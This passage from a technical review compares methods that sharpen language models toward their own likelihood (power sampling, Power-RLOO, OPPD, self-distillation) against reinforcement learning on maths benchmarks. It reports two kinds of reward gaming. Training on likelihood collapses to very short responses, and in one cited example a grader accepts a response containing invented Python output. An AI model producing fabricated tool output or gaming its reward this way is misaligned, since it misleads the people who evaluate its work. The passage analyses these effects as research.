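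| Best-of-N with resampling | 70.0 / 29.7 | 76.9 / 32.6 | 45.6 / 26.5 |
| Power-RLOO | collapsed | 78.4 / 41.0 | 43.6 / 29.2 |

On MATH500, the variant with resampling came within a point of Power-SMC for every model, using a quarter as many candidates as Power-SMC's standard setting. This is good evidence that the mathematics gains don't require the correct weights. But on GPQA, the variant scored below Power-SMC for every model and below ordinary sampling for two of the three. No simple method matched Power-SMC on both benchmarks. Ordinary best-of-N with average log-probability did slightly better than Power-SMC on GPQA but trailed it by about three points on MATH500 for two models.

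The table also gives a separate check on the earlier results. Power-SMC scored 70.6% for Qwen2.5-7B, close to the 71.5% that Azizi and colleagues reported, and low temperature again accounted for most of the gain. However, the base score was about eleven points lower than in the earlier papers. The gain over the base model therefore depends heavily on the test procedure, because scores after sharpening vary less than base scores do.

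### Training towards the target

If the samplers' outputs do not follow the power distribution, their accuracy is weak evidence of how useful that distribution is. Talwar and colleagues therefore trained models towards it with a method they call Power-RLOO. The method uses the self-reward, whose KL-regularised optimum is the power distribution.

Power-RLOO always samples at temperature 1/α, so the trained part of the model has to learn only the look-ahead factor that separates low-temperature sampling from the power distribution. For each token in a sampled response, the program does the following:

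1. It computes a cost, the trained model's log-probability of the token minus α times the base model's.
2. It adds up the costs from that token to the end of the response.
3. It subtracts the average of the same sum over the other responses in the batch.
4. It makes the token more likely if the result is negative and less likely if it is positive.

At the start of training, the penalty at each position is α − 1 times the Rényi entropy of the next-token distribution. Training therefore makes tokens that lead to predictable text more likely, as they should be under the power distribution.

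The loss equals the KL divergence from the power distribution minus the constant log Z, so when the loss falls, the divergence falls by the same amount. Talwar and colleagues can therefore measure progress directly, which they can't do with the samplers. But because log Z is unknown, they can't tell from the loss how much divergence remains. The claim that Power-RLOO comes closer to the target than the samplers is based largely on its likelihoods, which rise with α as expected.

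They trained for 200 steps at each of α = 1.5, 2, 3 and 4, with 320 responses per step. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Power-RLOO had the highest score on both benchmarks, leading the next best method by 4.5 points (about nine questions) on GPQA but by only 1.4 points (seven problems) on MATH500. For Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, it trailed Power-SMC on MATH500.

For the Qwen2.5-7B base model, training collapsed to very short responses. The power distribution favours short responses because they have fewer token probabilities to multiply together. Talwar and colleagues argue that the samplers avoided this collapse because they never reached the power distribution. If so, the power distribution at α = 4 is a bad target for this model, and the samplers work partly because they fail to match it.

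Power-RLOO also tested how raising α affects variety. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MATH500, pass@k fell as α increased, but at α = 1.5 it was still higher than the untrained model's at large k. Sharpening can raise pass@k if the model spreads probability more thinly over wrong responses than over correct ones. Suppose a model gives the correct response with probability 0.02 and each of 98 wrong responses with probability 0.01. At α = 1.5, the probability of the correct response rises to 0.028, and pass@64 rises from 73% to 84%. On the toy prompt, where the most likely response is wrong, the same exponent lowers accuracy from 32% to 28%.

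The fall at higher α casts doubt on Azizi and colleagues' claim that the matching pass@k curves of Power-SMC and Karan and Du's sampler confirm that both draw from the same target. Two samplers that stop short of a target in similar ways could also have matching curves, and a model trained towards the target at α = 4 lost the variety that both samplers kept. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two experiments used different models.

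### Moving the sampler into training

In *Sharpen Without Search*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) obtained stronger results from training, partly by changing what the training favours. Their method, on-policy power distillation (OPPD), runs Power-SMC during training. The model being trained writes 16 candidates, and a frozen copy of the original model scores them. Training then makes each candidate more likely in proportion to its weight. An optional second term keeps the model's next-token probabilities close to those of the original model at low temperature.

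OPPD also removes the advantage of stopping early by continuing to lower a finished candidate's weight at the average rate of the unfinished ones. The exact power distribution makes no such adjustment. This difference may help explain why OPPD worked on a base model while the purer method collapsed, but the two experiments also used different base models and losses, so the explanation still needs a direct test.

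The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 300 steps on questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, without using the answers. The table compares the trained model with the original model and with one trained by ordinary distillation, which uses only the original model's low-temperature token probabilities.

| | MATH500, temperature 1 | MATH500, temperature 0.25 | GSM8K, temperature 1 | GSM8K, temperature 0.25 |
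|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 50.25 | 70.13 | 59.25 | 76.13 |
| Ordinary distillation | 62.25 | 68.25 | 74.88 | 74.38 |
| OPPD | 73.25 | 78.50 | 86.50 | 91.13 |

Training raised the MATH500 score by 23 points at temperature 1 and by 8.4 points at temperature 0.25. The second figure is the fairer measure of what training added, because anyone can lower the temperature without training. Ordinary distillation added nothing at temperature 0.25, so the gain there came from information about whole responses. Two further runs reached 79.50% and 81.25%.

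On 250 of the problems, the untrained model scored 66.8% with one low-temperature answer and 79.2% with a 16-candidate sampler. The OPPD model scored 78.4% with one answer, so it achieved 94% of the sampler's gain using no more compute than ordinary generation.

The trained model was still only partly sharpened. In a related experiment with a smaller model, the team estimated the exponent that best related the model's token probabilities after training to those before it. The largest estimate was 2.02, well below the target of α = 4. On text the model wrote before training, the exponent was only 1.21. As with the samplers, much of the benefit seems to come well before the model reaches the target exponent.

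### What "matches reinforcement learning" can mean

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues also trained OPPD and GRPO from the same Qwen3-8B-Base checkpoint, with 9,600 sampled answers each. OPPD scored 3.75 points higher on MATH500 and 4.00 points higher on GSM8K, though each difference is between one and two standard errors. GRPO received no reward signal from 39% of its groups because every answer in them had the same reward. The team notes that both runs were small compared with published GRPO training, so the result doesn't show which method would score higher in larger runs.

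They describe the two methods as complementary because OPPD raised the MATH500 score of a GRPO-trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B model from 64.00% to 73.25%. But OPPD also reached 73.25% without GRPO. On GSM8K, the combination scored 79.38%, below the 86.50% from OPPD alone. The experiment therefore doesn't show a benefit from using both methods rather than OPPD alone on these two benchmarks.

Sharpening helps a model less when it has had more reinforcement learning. Ji and colleagues applied their sampler to DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL and raised its MATH500 score from 49.2% to 50.2%. OPPD raised the same model from 47.12% to 51.50%, with a 95% interval for the gain of 0.88 to 7.88 points. Low-temperature sampling lowered the model's score by eight points in the first study but made no difference in the second.

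The case for power sampling is strongest in mathematics with Qwen2.5 models of about seven billion parameters, where it recovers most of the gain from a standard GRPO run and usually scores two to four points lower. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues caution that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improves under many training signals, including rewards unrelated to correctness, so it may be unusually easy to sharpen. Power sampling recovers a smaller share of the gain with DeepSeek-Math-7B. On code, it can beat a model trained only on mathematics, but these experiments don't include a GRPO model trained on code.

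Larger models also gain from sharpening. For Qwen2.5-32B, Ji and colleagues raised MATH500 accuracy from 57.7% to 74.8%, and low temperature accounted for 10.5 points of that gain. Their method took 0.36 minutes per problem, compared with 4.1 minutes for Karan and Du's. For Qwen3-14B-Base, OPPD reached 84.0%, while the untrained model reached 82.0% at its better temperature. Neither experiment includes a GRPO version of the same model, so it remains unknown whether power sampling matches reinforcement learning at these sizes.

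## When can a model's own likelihood stand in for a task reward?

Sharpening helps Qwen models with mathematics, but it lowers accuracy on the toy prompt, where the base model's most likely response is wrong. Tomihari and Sato derive the exact rate at which the average of any reward changes as the exponent α increases.

### The covariance rule

The power distribution is proportional to exp(α log π_base(y)). As α rises, the logarithm of a response's probability changes at the rate

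log π_base(y) − E_α[log π_base]

where E_α is the average over responses from the power distribution at the current α. The first term comes from the exponent and the second from the normalising total. Responses with above-average log-likelihood gain probability, and the others lose it. To get the change in the average true reward r*, multiply each response's rate by its probability and its reward, then add up the results:

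d/dα E_α[r*] = Cov_α(r*, log π_base)

The covariance is positive when responses with higher rewards tend to have higher log-likelihoods. If the reward is 0 or 1 and the accuracy is p, the covariance equals p(1 − p) times the gap between the average log-likelihood of correct responses and that of wrong ones.

On the toy prompt at α = 1, the average log-likelihood is −1.37 for correct responses and −0.96 for wrong ones. Accuracy therefore changes by 0.32 × 0.68 × (−0.41) = −0.089 per unit of α. Swapping the probabilities of A and C makes the most likely response correct, and accuracy then rises with α.

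| α | Accuracy, toy prompt | Rate of change | Accuracy, A and C swapped | Rate of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.0% | −0.089 | 52.0% | +0.144 |
| 2 | 24.2% | −0.075 | 67.2% | +0.141 |
| 4 | 11.3% | −0.050 | 87.2% | +0.063 |

The covariance can change sign as α rises, so a little sharpening can help even when the most likely response is wrong. Suppose a model gives the correct response with probability 0.30, one wrong response with probability 0.31, and 390 other wrong responses with probability 0.001 each. Sharpening first removes the rare errors, so accuracy rises from 30% to 48% at α = 2. Further sharpening shifts probability to the slightly more likely wrong response, and accuracy falls to 34% at α = 20 and towards zero as α keeps rising.

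The same derivation applies to any tilted policy. As 1/β rises, the average true reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance, under the tilted policy, between the true reward and the reward used in the tilt. If the two rewards are the same, this covariance is a variance, which is never negative, so a smaller β cannot lower the average reward. If the tilt uses a substitute such as log-likelihood, the covariance can be negative, and a smaller β can then lower the average true reward.

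### How well do the experiments test the rule?

Tomihari and Sato tested the rule on MATH500 with artificial rewards. They used a hash function to assign each response an arbitrary number, then combined that number with noise and the response's log-likelihood in varying proportions. Power sampling changed the combined reward roughly in proportion to its covariance with log-likelihood. This result was nearly guaranteed, because power sampling raises likelihood and should not change the average of an arbitrary number. Any method that selects likely text should give a similar linear relationship.

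They also tried a model with random weights. Power sampling raised its average log-likelihood per token from −13.4 to −12.4, while accuracy stayed at zero. Likelihood can therefore rise without any gain in accuracy, but this model never answered correctly, so there were no correct responses for sharpening to make more or less likely. A model that is often right but whose most likely responses are wrong would test the rule better.

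The experiments score responses by log-likelihood per token, but the rule uses the total over the response. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, low-temperature sampling had a higher average score than power sampling (−0.061 against −0.077) but lower accuracy (68.3% against 71.4%), so this score does not reliably rank sampling methods. The score was more useful for choosing among responses to the same problem. Picking the highest-scoring of four low-temperature responses gave 75.6% accuracy, with less computation than one run of Karan and Du's sampler usually needs.

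### Power self-distillation

Tomihari and Sato use the term "power self-distillation" for fine-tuning a model on its own power-sampled answers. They tested it on MATH500 with four models. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Base, ordinary sampling | Base, power sampling | Distilled, ordinary sampling | Distilled, low temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 50.8 | 71.4 | 64.3 | 72.2 |
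| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.0 | 70.6 | 63.1 | 66.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 44.9 | 51.3 | 47.0 | 45.7 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO | 47.0 | 51.0 | 49.4 | 50.0 |

The distilled Qwen2.5-Math-7B model matches power sampling, but the model before distillation already reaches 68.3% at low temperature, so distillation adds only about four points to that result. Fine-tuning took less than an hour on one GPU, while generating the training answers took more than a day.

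The distilled model's accuracy can be at most √(KL/2) below the power distribution's, where KL is the average forward divergence from the power distribution to the model. This bound is loose for long responses. A divergence of only 0.001 nats per token over 679 tokens gives a bound of 58 percentage points.

Some of the measured improvement also comes from formatting. On GPQA, distillation raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 10.0% to 27.5%, but random guessing among four options would score 25%. In a geometry example from Tomihari and Sato, the base model's ordinary response correctly derived the answer, 17, but the grader rejected it for lacking the required formatting. The power-sampled response passed, even though it included Python output that no program had produced.

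Training directly on likelihood worked less well. Tomihari and Sato ran GRPO with the self-reward at three values of β, including 0.33, for which the exact optimum is the power distribution at about α = 4. Accuracy under ordinary sampling was between 49.5% and 52.2%, compared with 50.8% before training. The average log-likelihood per token rose only to about −0.2, well below power sampling's −0.077, so these runs provide little evidence about how accurate the exact optimum would be.

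### Where the improvement comes from

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) argue in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that the gain from self-improvement is computational, so it does not conflict with the data-processing inequality, a theorem that processing data cannot add information about its source. A model can score a finished response in one pass, but finding its most likely response is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known algorithm can always do it efficiently. Training can store the result of a computationally intensive search so that the model produces it directly.

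Huang and colleagues define sharpening as moving probability towards the response with the highest self-reward. With log-likelihood as the self-reward, the target is the single most likely response. The power distribution puts all its probability on that response in the limit as α grows, but training doesn't have to reach this limit. They prove that greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, finds the most likely response once its probability exceeds one half. In the earlier two-token example, greedy decoding from the base model starts with `b` and misses `ab`. At α = 2, `ab` has a probability of 0.55, so greedy decoding finds it.

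The cost of the search depends on how often the base model already gives its most likely response. Huang and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient:

C_cov = average over prompts of 1/π_base(y_best|x)

where y_best is the most likely response. The toy prompt contributes 2, because C has probability 0.5. A 500-token response contributes about 150 if each token has probability 0.99, but nearly 10²³ if each has probability 0.9. A few prompts can therefore dominate the average.

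For the hardest families of models, any algorithm that only samples and scores responses needs a number of samples roughly proportional to C_cov. Supervised training on best-of-N responses comes close to this minimum. Huang and colleagues also prove that reinforcement learning with deliberate exploration can avoid the dependence on coverage if the models have enough structure and the best response is clearly more likely than any other. In their example, the logits are linear in known features, though they acknowledge that someone who knew such a model's parameters could sharpen it by rescaling them.

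None of this establishes that the most likely response is correct. To test whether it tends to be, the team sampled up to 50 responses per problem and kept the one with the highest total log-likelihood. This beat ordinary sampling for every combination of model and task, and most of the gain came within the first 10 or 20 samples. Results were mixed compared with greedy decoding, though every model improved on at least one task.

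Correct responses also tended to have higher likelihoods than wrong ones in every combination. But these comparisons pool different problems, and responses to easy problems could be both more likely and more often correct. The covariance rule requires likelihood and correctness to be related among responses to the same prompt, so the best-of-N results are stronger evidence for that relationship.

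Accuracy sometimes fell as N grew, which Huang and colleagues trace to two causes. Some models were too weak on a task for likelihood to be informative. In other cases, including GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, the search selected short responses that left out useful reasoning. Scoring by average log-likelihood per token or by majority vote usually worked better. A majority vote also pools responses that reach the same answer in different words, while total likelihood ranks them against each other.

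Supervised training on the best of 50 responses raised Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy relative to greedy decoding by 19% on MATH but only 2% on GSM8K, measured at the best checkpoint in each run. Mistral-7B spent about 90% of its training steps recovering from an initial drop before it improved.

### Why training on likelihood collapses

Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, compare likelihood and task reward within the same reinforcement learning framework. Only the objective changes:

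| Objective | Reward | KL penalty | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | correctness | none | any policy that gives only correct responses |
| Pure sharpening | log π_base | none | the most likely response |
| Tempered sampling | none | towards π_base^α | proportional to π_base^α |
| Tilted sampling | correctness | β times the divergence from π_base^α | proportional to π_base^α exp(r/β) |

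They trained two three-billion-parameter models for 500 steps on MATH problems and tested them on MATH500. They also tested power sampling and beam search, which builds several responses in parallel and keeps the most likely partial ones. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 58.3 | 38.2 |
| Power sampling, α = 4 | 65.8 | 46.3 |
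| Beam search | 69.2 | 44.8 |
| Pure sharpening, best checkpoint | 63.5 | 40.9 |
| Pure sharpening, last checkpoint | 19.6 | 1.9 |
| Pure sharpening at fixed length, last checkpoint | 60.0 | 44.5 |
| Task reward, last checkpoint | 66.9 | 51.5 |

Training on likelihood first helped and then ruined both models. The problem was the objective, not the optimisation. In a similar run with a larger model, the training reward rose throughout, while responses became shorter and accuracy rose before falling sharply.

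As with Power-RLOO, the cause is length, because every added token lowers a response's total log-probability or leaves it unchanged. Suppose each token has a probability of 0.5 in a ten-token reply and 0.98 in a 500-token solution. The reply is about 24 times as likely as the solution, even though each of its tokens is less likely. At α = 4, that ratio grows to about 320,000.

Mittal and colleagues confirmed this by making every training response the same length. The program ignored the end-of-response marker, continued to the token limit and scored all the tokens, so stopping early no longer helped. Sharpening then remained fairly stable. During testing, responses still ended at the first marker. The experiment isolates the cause, but fixing the length is an awkward remedy because it also trains the model on text written after the answer has ended.

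Stopping at the best checkpoint also avoids the collapse, but choosing that checkpoint by accuracy requires problems with known answers. A developer who has those answers could also use them to compute a task reward.

Sharpening did better on the Qwen model than the paper's overall conclusion suggests. Beam search beat task reward on MATH500, and power sampling beat task reward on Minerva, 30.7% to 27.2%. For Llama, task reward clearly beat every form of sharpening on MATH500.

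### Harder problems

The team then trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct for 1,000 steps on harder problems and tested it on AIME and the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT). Each cell shows pass@1 then pass@16, in per cent. Results for the trained models are from the last checkpoint.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 29.5 / 45.6 | 27.6 / 40.0 | 9.4 / 21.1 |
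| Power sampling, α = 1 | 22.4 / 47.8 | 16.0 / 28.9 | 5.5 / 15.6 |
| Power sampling, α = 4 | 27.6 / 52.2 | 24.4 / 31.1 | 6.9 / 21.1 |
| Tempered sampling, α = 1.25 | 35.2 / 62.2 | 28.3 / 52.2 | 15.3 / 28.9 |
| Task reward | 40.9 / 66.7 | 32.2 / 52.2 | 16.6 / 32.2 |
| Tilted sampling, α = 1, β = 0.0001 | 45.3 / 71.1 | 35.8 / 56.7 | 16.0 / 32.2 |

Training with the task reward raised both pass@1 and pass@16 on all three benchmarks. This doesn't contradict the results of Yue and colleagues, whose base models often needed tens or hundreds of samples to overtake the trained ones.

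Power sampling at α = 4 had a lower pass@1 than ordinary sampling on every benchmark, but an implementation problem may explain this. At α = 1, the power distribution is the base model and the sampler should accept every revision. Its accuracy should therefore match ordinary sampling, but it was 12 points lower on AIME 2025, and 11 points lower on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-3B. Raising α from 1 to 4 in the same program improved pass@1 on all three hard benchmarks.

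The tempered sampling results add to the doubt. Training towards α = 1.25, with no task reward, gave a large gain on HMMT and higher pass@16 throughout. Sharpening shortens responses, so if the tests used the same 4,096-token limit as training, part of the gain may come from more responses finishing within it. At α = 2 and 4, the final models were worse than the base model on all three benchmarks.

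Under the mixed objective, the task reward overcomes the length bias only if 1/β exceeds α times the gap between the log-likelihoods of the wrong and correct responses. At α = 4 and β = 0.01, a correct solution loses to a short wrong reply if its log-likelihood is more than 25 nats lower. An extra 250 tokens at 0.1 nats each are enough to reach that limit. Qwen2.5-3B collapsed to 19.4% on MATH500 with these settings. At β = 0.0001, where the limit is 2,500 nats, it scored 65.6%.

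Adding mild sharpening to a strong task reward made little difference. At β = 0.0001, raising α from 1 to 1.25 improved HMMT accuracy by two points but lowered AIME 2025 accuracy by almost four.

### Random and confidence-based rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that carried little or no information about correctness. Random rewards raised its MATH500 accuracy by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct labels. Rewarding incorrect labels raised it by 24.1 points, rewarding agreement with the model's majority answer by 27.1, and rewarding correct formatting alone by 13.8.

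The gain from random rewards must come from the training procedure, because the KL-regularized optimum cannot explain it. If every response is equally likely to be rewarded, all responses have the same average reward, so the optimum is the reference policy.

*Spurious Rewards* attributes the gains from training on random rewards to clipping in GRPO, which can reinforce behaviour that the model already favours. Suppose a token has probability 0.9 when sampled and the clipping range is 20% either way. The upper limit is 1.08, which no probability can reach, so clipping never stops an increase, but it does stop decreases at 0.72. Random rewards push the probability up and down equally often, so the token tends to gain probability. For a token at 0.02, the limits are 0.024 and 0.016, so clipping can stop changes in both directions. The asymmetry appears only when training takes several gradient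 steps on the same batch, because clipping has no effect on the first step.

Whether this drift helps depends on the model. Shao and colleagues found that spurious rewards that improve Qwen models often fail to improve Llama 3 or OLMo 2, and they recommend testing training methods on several model families. The pattern fits the covariance rule if Qwen's high-probability responses are unusually likely to be correct.

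Confidence rewards carry more information than random ones. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) introduces Intuitor, which replaces the task reward in GRPO with "self-certainty", a measure of how far the model's next-token distributions are from uniform. With two possible tokens, equal probabilities score zero, 0.9 and 0.1 score 0.51 nats, and 0.99 and 0.01 score 1.61. Because the score is averaged over the response, it doesn't automatically favour short answers as total likelihood does. But it rewards confident errors, and training on it can make the model more confident in them.

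Memorised test answers may also explain why models improve when trained on uninformative rewards. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable reinforcement learning results to data contamination, and studies random rewards, inverted rewards and rewards for matching a common wrong answer. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that spurious rewards activate memorised shortcuts, and looks for the layers responsible. It counts a question as leaked if the model gets it wrong before training and right afterwards. This weakens the argument, because a model that had learned to reason better would also get such questions right.

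In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that spurious rewards can help without contamination. They find that clipping makes the model's outputs more deterministic, but that reducing entropy is not enough to improve performance. They consider their training data clean because none of it appears among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math. However, the model could still have memorised benchmark answers, and training on new problems could make those answers easier to produce. Testing on problems written after the base model's release would largely remove that possibility.
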